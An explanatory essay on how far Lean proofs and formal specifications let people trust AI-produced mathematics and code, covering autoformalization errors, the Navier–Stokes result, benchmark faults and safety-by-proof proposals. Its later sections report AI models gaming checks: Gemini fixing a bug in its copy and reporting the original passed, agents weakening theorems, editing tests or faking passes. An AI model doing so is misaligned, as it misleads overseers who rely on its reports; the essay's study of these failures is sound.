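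Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, answered that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question, but in two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which appeared in two problem collections in 1997. The proof seemed to have no bearing on the harder one, which came from a 1996 paper. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it in the collections, though he called this pure speculation. As weak evidence against it, he noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so Erdős and his co-authors may have overlooked it. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he meant, but the Lean proof is valid either way.

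### Code that goes with a paper

OpenAI's October 2026 release included 290 theorems with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper's claimed result is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead a corollary from the same paper. Buzzard considered the corollary an impressive result.

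OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every main theorem. Buzzard had the impression that OpenAI published the papers before some of the translations were finished. But a reader who knows only that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that in many cases the release's prose and Lean versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways".

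A mathematician who knows Lean can find the error in the Fermat example by reading two lines. Other statements take much longer to check because Mathlib lacks the definitions they need. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code in addition to Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions behind the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. They include definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 finite simple groups that belong to none of the general families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of these groups.

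He thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable, because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on a given list. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so a proof makes that kind of mistake unlikely. But if a definition let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal the mistake.

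### How often do AI models mistranslate?

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often AI systems write statements that compile but are not faithful. They asked eight systems to translate, but not prove, 227 statements from university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. The best system was an agent that used GPT-5.2 and could look up definitions and test its drafts in Lean. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong.

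Lean's error messages were partly responsible, because an agent can get rid of an error by changing the theorem. Nearly half of the additional translations that compiled with Lean's feedback failed the judges' test.

Newer models did much better. For both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.2 accepted translations of 83% of the statements. A closer review found that only 4 of the 54 rejected translations were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with this review, so it was partly judging its own translations, but results from the same procedure had agreed well with human reviewers' judgments on earlier cases. Textbook theorems are probably an easier test than new research, which often needs definitions that Mathlib lacks.

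In one sample, pairs of the human reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases. One disputed translation was about a homomorphism, a map that respects multiplication. It stated only that the map was injective, so that it never sends two different elements to the same place. The map's type in Lean already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Two reviewers rejected the translation and one accepted it. They disagreed about whether a property guaranteed by the type counts as part of the statement, and Lean has no rule for settling this.

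In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, quote several members of the Lean community who examined the results. Meta had reported translating 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy could not find any translated statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly with other AI models.

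### Did OpenAI solve the right Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. Fefferman, in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official description of the problem, asked for a proof of any one of four statements:

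| Statement | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| B | Repeating | None | The flow always stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Any smooth force that fades away | The flow can break down |
| D | Repeating | Any smooth force that fades away | The flow can break down |

OpenAI announced proofs of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* on 8 September 2026. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force produces a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify a Lean version.

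The force disappointed many experts. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most of them had been thinking about a fluid that blows up by itself, whereas OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived force. Ten days after the announcement, three mathematicians proved that this blow-up disappears without the force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the prize problem was settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Diego Córdoba, who helped develop the approach that OpenAI's proof relied on, thought including a force made sense because forces act on every known fluid. Fefferman himself told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

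This disagreement is similar to the one between Hart and Fuller about the truck in the park. It is about whether statement C served the purpose of the prize. Nobody disputes what C means or that OpenAI proved it. Fefferman had written that the four options would give solvers some leeway "while retaining the heart of the problem", so in 2000 he evidently thought C retained it. Silvestre and others now think it did not.

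The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) gives the institute sole authority to decide whether a solution has answered the questions in the official description. For most of the prize problems, if a counterexample shows only that the problem needs rewording, the institute can give its author a smaller award. This provision does not cover Navier–Stokes. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize.

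Fefferman's original description also had a gap, which a perfect Lean translation would have reproduced. Statements B and D are about flows that repeat in space, and he later added a correction saying that the pressure must repeat too. Without this condition, a pressure that fell steadily in one direction could push the whole fluid along with no outside force.

### A Lean proof that differs from the prose

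Bastounis and colleagues separately object that the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean is not a translation of OpenAI's prose proof, and so doesn't show that the prose is right. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong.

They give a simple example of how this can happen. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. A faulty proof of this factorises the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That is wrong, because when *x* is 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When someone gave GPT-6 Astra the faulty proof and asked for a Lean version, it returned a correct proof that used the right factors. The theorem is true and Lean has checked it, but the original argument is still wrong.

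They found two differences of this kind in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. A lemma in the prose bounds a function and its first *m* derivatives, given bounds on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result requires bounds on the first *m* + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker. In another place, the prose and the Lean code use different arguments and reach different bounds on an effect of the pressure. The Lean proof still reaches the final theorem, so it evidently doesn't need the bounds in the prose.

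Such differences are unsurprising, because an AI model that writes a Lean proof typically keeps revising it until the kernel accepts it. If a step in the prose is wrong or just awkward to write in Lean, the model can replace it.

Someone who only wants to know whether statement C is true can ignore these differences, as long as the Lean version of C is faithful. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt that OpenAI's result is correct, though they describe the prose as mostly incomprehensible. The differences matter more to mathematicians who want to learn from the prose or use one of its lemmas in their own work.

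Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, have since written a more readable account of the argument. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), they construct a flow that almost satisfies the equations. In *Part II* (2026), they add rapid pulses that cancel most of the error and leave only a smooth force. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026) followed in November. Mathematicians can check these papers without relying on Lean.

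### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a theorem that seems to show that AI can never be fully reliable at autoformalization. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation containing a number *n* and several unknowns. The author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *N* exists.

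The equation *x* + *y* − *n* = 0 has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 for every *n*, so there is no *N*. An AI model can still write a Lean version that compiles. Mathlib's function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, much as subtraction returns 0 when the usual answer is negative. So *N*, which the textbook failed to define, becomes 0 in the Lean version, *r* becomes 1, and the kernel accepts the proof.

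The theorem says that no program can determine, for every such equation with nine or more unknowns, whether *N* exists. The proof uses the fact that polynomial equations can imitate computer programs:

1. For any program, there is an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops on input *n*.
2. So *N* exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
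3. Determining this for every program is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program stops on one given input. Turing proved that no program can solve even that in every case.

Definitions with more alternations of "for every" and "there is" make the problem harder still, with no upper limit on the difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

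That conclusion depends on a very demanding requirement: the translator must return either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible, so it has to find out whether *N* exists. But people can translate "the present king of France is bald" into German without knowing whether France has a king. Similarly, a translator can write the textbook's remark in Lean as a conditional: if *N* is the smallest such number and *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), then the identity holds. If the author meant to assert that *N* exists, the translator can write that as a separate claim and leave it unproved.

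The theorem therefore rules out a program that settles every hidden assumption, but it is weak evidence of how well AI models can translate the theorems mathematicians actually write. The tests by Zhang and colleagues are better evidence. The example shows why reviewers should look for places where Lean supplies a default value for an expression that ordinary mathematics leaves undefined.

### Checking a statement

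The simplest precaution is to keep the statement short and build it from definitions that many people have already used and checked. This worked for the Riemann hypothesis, but many areas of mathematics still lack such definitions. This is one reason Avigad and colleagues want mathematicians to build a comprehensive, high-quality library. However, a mistake in one shared definition affects every theorem that relies on it.

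Reviewers can also compare the English and Lean statements clause by clause. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that tells an AI model to find the part of the Lean statement that corresponds to each object, condition and conclusion in the English. The model must then look for anything in the Lean statement that the English does not require, such as an extra condition. People tend to skip this second comparison, but an extra condition can make a theorem much easier to prove.

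Test cases help find particular mistakes. Trying zeros in the Fermat statement reveals the problem immediately. Another good test is to find an example that meets all of a theorem's conditions, because if the conditions contradict each other, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. A finite set of test cases can still miss an error that appears only in other cases.

A more general test is to check what a formal statement implies and what implies it. The statement may be too weak if it doesn't imply something it should, or too strong if it doesn't follow from something that should be enough to prove it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) automated this test and tried it on 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements, some of which contained deliberate errors. The automated test detected 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a language model acting as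 a judge, and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones.

The method has two weaknesses. First, someone has to translate the expected consequences into Lean too, and those translations can be wrong. Second, in ordinary logic, any two provable statements imply each other. For example, we can prove that there are infinitely many odd numbers and that there are infinitely many primes, so each statement implies the other, although they mean different things. Mohammad and Sheikh's method can tell such statements apart only because it limits each proof search to 30 seconds, which is usually too little time to prove a hard theorem from scratch.

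Two people or AI systems can also translate the same sentence separately and try to prove that their versions are equivalent. Here too, the proofs must not simply establish each version from scratch, so Zhang and colleagues required each proof to use the statement it started from. They compared 183 pairs of Lean statements that had already passed their faithfulness test, and an automated search proved 113 pairs equivalent. The rest may be equivalent as well. Agreement is weaker evidence when both translators are language models, since they may make the same mistake.

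A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI combines some of these checks. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom challenged AI models to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. They took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures, a public library maintained by Google DeepMind. They translated the other 18 with AI, and Bloom checked each one against the original problem. Comparator then made sure that every submitted proof was about exactly the approved statement. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI models had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October.

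Some problems had to be changed as well as translated. One asks how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, at least if the usual axioms settle it. The benchmark accepts only proofs and disproofs, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned the question into three conjectures, one for each number. When a problem contained several possible questions, Bloom picked the one he thought best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. Although he knows these problems exceptionally well, these choices still depend on one person's judgement.

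Even a standard term can have several readings. The density of a set of whole numbers is the proportion of numbers that belong to it as one counts higher and higher. The even numbers have density 1/2. The numbers with an odd number of digits have no exact density, because their proportion never settles. They make up 9 of the first 99 numbers, 909 of the first 999, and 909 of the first 9,999. The set does have an upper density of 10/11 and a lower density of 1/11, which are the highest and lowest levels the proportion keeps returning to.

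In an earlier experiment that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, an AI agent worked on an Erdős problem that used the word "density" without specifying which kind. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version for lower density is still open. People can still disagree about which version Erdős meant, even though it is clear which ones the agent resolved.

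## When can a program written by an AI model be trusted?

A program raises the same two questions as a theorem. Does it meet its formal specification, and does the specification describe what people want? If an AI model supplies a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and a trusted checker accepts the proof, then the program meets the specification even if the model is dishonest or incompetent. The model could still sabotage the program, but only in ways that the specification allows.

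### Code that carries its own proof

Programmers had to deal with code from strangers long before language models existed. An application often runs faster if part of it runs inside the operating system, but a mistake there can corrupt the whole computer. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed a way to accept such code from anyone, and Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), worked out the theory in more detail. The method has four steps:

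1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, which is a formal description of what a program may do.
2. The author writes a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software goes through the program's instructions and computes a formula. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
4. The software checks that the author's proof really proves this formula. If it does, the program can run without any further checks.

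In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the operating system keeps a table in which each user has an entry containing a tag and a piece of data. A user's program may read its own entry, but it may change the data only if the tag is not zero, and it may not read or change anyone else's entry. If the program contains an instruction that changes the data, the formula includes the claim that the program may write to that address. The policy permits the write only if the tag is not zero, so the program's author can finish the proof if the program tests the tag first and skips the change when the tag is zero. If someone later deletes the test, the software computes a different formula, and the old proof no longer works.

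The usual alternative to proof-carrying code was to accept only code digitally signed by a trusted person or compiler. Necula considered this weak because even trusted people can make mistakes or act maliciously. With proof-carrying code, a recipient has to trust only the checking software and the safety policy.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than those made with other safe methods. But the policy was about memory, so a filter could obey it and still select the wrong messages.

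In 1996, Necula and Lee thought the difficulty of producing proofs automatically was one of the most serious obstacles to using the method widely. AI models are now removing this obstacle. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about part of a verified compiler in about 96 hours. The essay's author had needed several months to write a comparable proof by hand. The essay describes a possible future in which AI models write both software and proofs, and a verified compiler translates the software, so that users have to trust only the specification and the proof checker.

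### Explanations, tests and proofs

People usually have to judge an AI model's code on weaker evidence than a proof.

| Evidence | What it covers | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model's explanation or comments | Whatever the model chose to mention | Whether the explanation is true, clear and complete |
| Passing tests | The inputs that someone tried | Whether other inputs would work, and whether the expected answers are right |
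| A proof | Every input that the specification covers | Whether the specification describes what they want |

An AI model's explanation of its code can be convincing but wrong. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an example involving Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code. In 2025, a developer asked Claude for help when the tool crashed. Claude attributed the crash to a complicated function, rewrote it, and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The tool's creator reviewed the change and found the explanation plausible. The crash had disappeared, but the tool now produced no output. The original function had been fine. The tool had crashed because two of the developer's files had names that differed only in capitalisation, which macOS treats as the same name.

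Comments in code are also explanations, and a compiler ignores them. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 project in which Claude Code translated an old research paper into Lean. On rare occasions, the agent misunderstood a concept, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and then relied on those comments in later work. Lean did not report an error, because the code was well formed. The mistakes took so long to fix that the project's supervisor thought doing the work by hand would have been quicker. AI models have improved a great deal since 2025, but their explanations are still prose that somebody has to interpret.

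Tests are more objective than explanations. Vendetect's tests failed after Claude's change, which showed that something was wrong however good the explanation sounded. But a test checks only the inputs it uses. An example in *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for verified programs, is a test that a function returns 5 when its input is 3. A program can even pass a known set of tests by storing the expected answers. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) lists this among the bad habits of AI coding agents, along with changing the tests and pretending that they passed.

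Trail of Bits also asked three leading models of the time to translate a C function that adds 1 to an integer into Python. All three returned a function that computes *n* + 1. Tests with ordinary numbers would show no difference between the two versions. But if *n* is the largest 32-bit integer, 2,147,483,647, the result is undefined in C and 2,147,483,648 in Python. Whether the translation is acceptable depends on what the C programmer expected to happen in that case, which the code does not record.

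A proof would cover that case too, but only after someone had decided what the specification should require. (The proof is about the program as the language's rules define it, so faulty hardware or unverified code around the program can still cause trouble.)

### How to specify sorting

Suppose someone asks an AI model for a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that, for every input, each number in the output must be less than or equal to the next one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order. The proof that it does is trivial, and any checker should accept it.

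We must also require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, with each number appearing exactly as many times in both. If we required only that every number in the output come from the input, the program could still return an empty list. Also requiring every number in the input to appear in the output would rule out the empty list, but the program could still turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 or 1, 1, 3.

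For each list of numbers, only one output is both in order and a rearrangement of the input. The smallest number has to come first, as many times as it appears in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. The same two conditions can allow more than one output for a list of customers sorted by surname, because they don't determine which of two customers named Smith comes first.

The specification still leaves out a lot that people care about:

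- **Running time.** A program could try every rearrangement until it found one in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion rearrangements, so at a billion a second this could take 77 years.
- **Side effects.** In most programming languages, a program could sort the list correctly and also delete a file or send a copy of the list to a stranger.
- **Leaks.** The time the program takes may depend on the numbers, so someone who measures it could learn something about them.

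seL4's proofs also do not cover leaks of this kind, which are a serious problem in cryptography. Trail of Bits points out that most languages give programmers no way to require that a program always take the same time, and that compilers may undo programmers' attempts to ensure this. The company has extended a widely used compiler so that it can preserve this property.

People can add such requirements to the specification one at a time, but nobody has a complete list of everything a sorting program should not do. Similarly, nobody writing a park rule about vehicles in 1958 could have listed every future kind of vehicle.

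### What "remove duplicates" means

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. For example, a user might ask for a program to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. This could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A specification can express either meaning exactly, but only the user knows which one is right.

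AI models can write specifications as well as programs, though someone has to check the specifications. Even partial specifications are useful. Lahiri reports that language models wrote conditions that a program's output should meet, and these caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a collection of Java projects.

Lahiri recommends testing whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects outputs deliberately altered to be wrong. He used this method on specifications that GPT-4 had written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. One was for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required that every element of the result be in both lists, and that no element appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but the automated test showed that an empty result satisfies it whatever the input lists contain. Correcting it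 requires changing "if an element is in the result, it is in both lists" to "an element is in the result if and only if it is in both lists".

This is nearly the same mistake as in the sorting example, and experts who were looking for such mistakes missed it. The automated tests also found two more specifications with the wrong label and two with inconsistencies caused by copying and pasting.

Another approach is to ask the user about specific cases. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped to develop, generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they disagree. For a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, the user might have to say whether 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A "no" means that the result should contain each element only once, so TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a small study with 15 professional developers, which used benchmark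 problems, the proportion of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The method is attractive because most people find it easier to answer a question about an example than to read a formula, but it can't reveal a misunderstanding about a case that nobody thought to ask about.

### A specification that covers no inputs

*Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared ways of evaluating AI-written specifications. GPT-5.6 Sol used four methods to write specifications for 350 Lean tasks from two benchmarks.

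On the 189 tasks from one benchmark, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the specifications as well formed, depending on the method. This doesn't show that the specifications described the tasks correctly. The researchers also tried to run each one on examples of right and wrong outputs. Of the 469 specifications that did not pass, 357 failed because of errors in the evaluation software, and the other results were inconclusive. In one case, GPT-5.6 wrote a reasonable specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates, but it scored zero because the software could not run it. The study therefore does not measure how often GPT-5.6 misunderstood a task.

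Its clearest result comes from specifications that the researchers wrote themselves. The task was to take a whole number *x* and return any larger whole number *y*. A specification for this normally has a precondition, which describes the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which describes the required output. One of their specifications had the correct postcondition, *y* > *x*. It accepted all six correct outputs and rejected all six wrong ones, so it would have received a perfect score if only the postcondition had been tested. But its precondition was "False", which no input can satisfy, so the specification covered no inputs and every program satisfied it.

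### Benchmarks with the wrong answers

*P³* (2026) compares eight benchmarks for verified programming. In six of them, the AI system receives the specification and has to write only the proof, or the program and the proof. The other two can also test how well the system writes the specification. They are *VERINA* (2025), which has 189 tasks that its creators validated by hand, and CLEVER, which has 161 tasks based on short Python problems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) is much larger, with 12,504 tasks in three languages, but it supplies the specifications.

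When VERINA's creators tested AI models on it in 2025, the best score for proofs was 4.9%, with one attempt at each task. In CLEVER's original evaluation, no system completed all the stages for more than one of the 161 tasks. These scores are now history. The latest results are from 2026:

| Benchmark | What the AI system had to write | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | A proof or a refutation | 189 of 189 | October |
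| CLEVER | A proof or a refutation | 113 of 143 | October |
| Vericoding (Lean) | A program and a proof | 95.0% of 423 | May |
| CLEVER | A specification, a program and a proof | 59 of 161 | May |
| AEGIS | A proof | 1,054 of 2,000 | October |

The October results come from Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*. They built EasyProver around one of Anthropic's Fable models, without extra training. It could not attempt 18 of the CLEVER tasks because they did not work in its version of Lean. In 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle had already proved 160 of the VERINA tasks and refuted 23, which means it proved that those 23 supplied programs did not meet their supplied specifications. Even tasks that people had validated by hand therefore contained mistakes.

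The vericoding result is from Yao, who tested GPT-5.4 on a subset of the benchmark. The model could search Mathlib, use Lean's feedback to correct its work, and make up to 50 attempts at each task.

The older benchmarks were so easy for EasyProver that its developers created a harder one, AEGIS. An AI agent wrote Rust solutions to programming problems, and a conventional program translated them into Lean. Proofs about these programs have to account for details such as integer overflow. With 30 minutes for each task, EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements. It proved 84.1% of the statements about special cases but only 31.0% of those that spelled out a full contract for the program.

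In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the CLEVER benchmark and found that the low score of 59 out of 161 was due mostly to faults in the benchmark, rather than to AI systems being bad at writing specifications. CLEVER accepts a specification only if the AI system can prove it equivalent to a reference specification written by people. The researchers ran three AI systems, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, used their work to look for errors in the references, and concluded that 80 of the 161 were faulty. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

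Many of the faults were small slips in Lean, such as a missing pair of brackets or an "and" that should have been "if … then". Nair and colleagues give an example about the area of a triangle. The reference was evidently meant to require that the area is 0 if the base is 0, and that otherwise twice the area divided by the base equals the height. But Lean grouped the symbols so that both requirements applied only if the base was 0. For a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3, an answer of 999 therefore satisfies the reference, although the area should be 3.

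In another 13 tasks, the reference was reasonable, but the English description had more than one defensible meaning and the AI systems had formalised a different one. Their specifications most often differed from the reference in which inputs they covered.

Proving programs correct did not reveal all the faulty specifications. For 34 of the tasks with faulty reference specifications, Claude wrote programs and proved that they met those specifications. The proofs are valid, but a user who relied on one might get 999 for the area of a triangle. A faulty specification is easier to notice if it is too strict, because then correct programs fail.

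When the systems could use their own specifications, the one based on Claude produced an acceptable specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 tasks that had no other defects. Here AI systems judged whether the specifications were acceptable, although the researchers inspected Claude's results. Each task is a single short function, and large programs are much harder to specify. On small tasks, AI models are now so good at proofs that a mistake is most likely to be in the specification.

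### Proofs about a different program

A proof can also be about the wrong program. Researchers gave an early version of Google's Gemini a sorting program with a deliberate error and asked for a test that would check it. Gemini corrected the error while copying the program, ran the test on the corrected copy, and reported that the program passed, even though the original still had the error.

If a program is too complicated to verify, an AI model may write a simpler one and prove that correct instead, even though the user wanted to find the bugs in the original. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models can also silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. A proof checker accepts the proof in either case, because it is valid for the simpler program or the weaker theorem.

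Formal code can still be sloppy, and an unnoticed assumption can make a proof nearly worthless. For example, someone might prove that a translation from Python into Lean preserves what every program does, but assume that every program eventually finishes. The proof would then not apply to programs that run forever.

Ganguly and colleagues try to prevent such substitutions by having one AI agent write the specification and requiring a different agent to prove or refute it without changing a word. A conventional program translates the Rust code into Lean, so the agent that writes the proof can't replace the code with something simpler. The researchers also ran the Rust and Lean versions on the same inputs and kept only programs whose results matched. Of the 2,356 problems they attempted, 2,045 passed this and all the other checks. The Rust and Lean versions of a program could still differ on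 an input that nobody tried.

AI models may also look for ways to make the checker accept an incorrect program, which is another reason to prevent them from changing the specification or the checking software.

### Which properties can people specify?

Memory safety is one of the easiest properties to specify. Necula and Lee defined it with two lists of addresses, those a program may read and those it may also write to. People may disagree about which addresses belong on the lists, but once they have chosen, the definition is unambiguous. It also works for any program, whatever its purpose.

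File and message formats are also well suited to formal specification. Computers can exchange messages only if they agree on what counts as a valid one, so engineers have already described most formats in detail. Lahiri describes an AI system called 3DGen that translates these descriptions from English into a formal language. A verified tool then generates a program from the translated description to read messages in that format. 3DGen has produced such programs for 20 standard network formats. Nobody has to prove separately that each program meets its specification, because the tool constructs the program from it, but the translation from English can still be wrong.

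"Treats users fairly" is much harder to specify. Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 100 people each. In one group 80 people would repay a loan, and in the other 40 would. A program that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 80% of one group and 40% of the other. This is fair if fairness means lending to everyone who would repay, but unfair if it means approving the same proportion of each group.

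The bank can write either definition into a specification, and a proof can then settle whether a program meets it, given a description of the applicants. But a proof can't settle which definition is right. That is a dispute about what "fair" means and what the bank owes its customers, much like Hart and Fuller's dispute about the truck. A formal definition moves the dispute earlier, to when the bank chooses the definition. This helps critics, who can see exactly what the bank chose and object to it. But the bank might also present the proof as if it had settled which definition is right.

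The description of the applicants is also a problem, because nobody can tell from the program's text who would repay a loan. A proof would have to assume something about which applicants would repay.

### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some researchers want to extend proofs from ordinary programs to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe an approach with three parts:

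- a "world model", which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI system meets the specification if the world behaves as described

The main argument for this approach is that a powerful AI system will meet many situations that nobody tested. If a failure could be catastrophic, people should want stronger evidence than a record of good behaviour. The proof could establish that the probability of harm is below some limit, without having to rule out harm entirely.

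The objection is that the proof depends on two descriptions that need interpretation, and one of them, the description of the world, may be wrong or incomplete. McCarthy's airport program needed a theory of pilots before anyone could prove that aeroplanes would land safely, and a general-purpose AI system would need a theory of almost everything its actions affect.

"Harm" is difficult to define for the same reason as "fair". Suppose the park council wants a proof that its gate never harms anybody. One night the gate stays shut when an ambulance arrives, and the patient dies. People could disagree about whether the gate harmed the patient or only failed to help, and lawyers and philosophers have argued about such questions for centuries. A formal definition of harm would have to classify the case one way or the other, and people could dispute the classification. An AI system that searches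 widely for actions the definition permits might also find some that the people who wrote it would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

This objection is strong against a guarantee that an AI system will never do anything harmful, but weaker against guarantees for narrow tasks. For a system that controls a chemical reactor, for example, engineers may have reliable equations for the temperature and pressure and agree on the limits that the reactor must not exceed.

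A more modest design would require no proof about the AI model's neural network. The model could act only by submitting programs, each with a proof that the program meets a specification people have approved. This is proof-carrying code, with the AI model as the untrusted source of the code. The design works only for tasks that people know how to specify.

### People check the question

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes a general division of labour in which people check the question and machines check the answer. He is responding to the worry that AI models produce text faster than anyone can read it, and says this division works by "shrinking what humans have to oversee". If a kernel checks the long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, people have to examine only the short statement.

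How much it shrinks depends on the definitions. In the Galois project, more than 60% of the Lean code consisted of definitions, which someone would have had to examine carefully to be confident in the result. The CLEVER audit found faults in about half of the specifications, even though they were short and people had written them for a benchmark. Even a short formula takes care to read, though less than a long proof. Miranda accepts that people who read the statement carelessly will be no better off than before.

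He also thinks that most of what people care about, including values and even love, could be expressed mathematically. This may be true, but it would not make choosing a definition easier. The bank in the example had two good formulas for fairness but none for choosing between them. Miranda himself writes that "wanting isn't obviously a thing you can outsource."

Machines can still help people examine the question. The members of the park council might see nothing wrong with a specification that keeps the gate shut for anything that has an engine and weighs more than 200 kilograms. But if one of them asks whether the gate will open for an ambulance, a proof assistant can confirm that it will stay shut. The council can then change the specification before anyone builds the gate.
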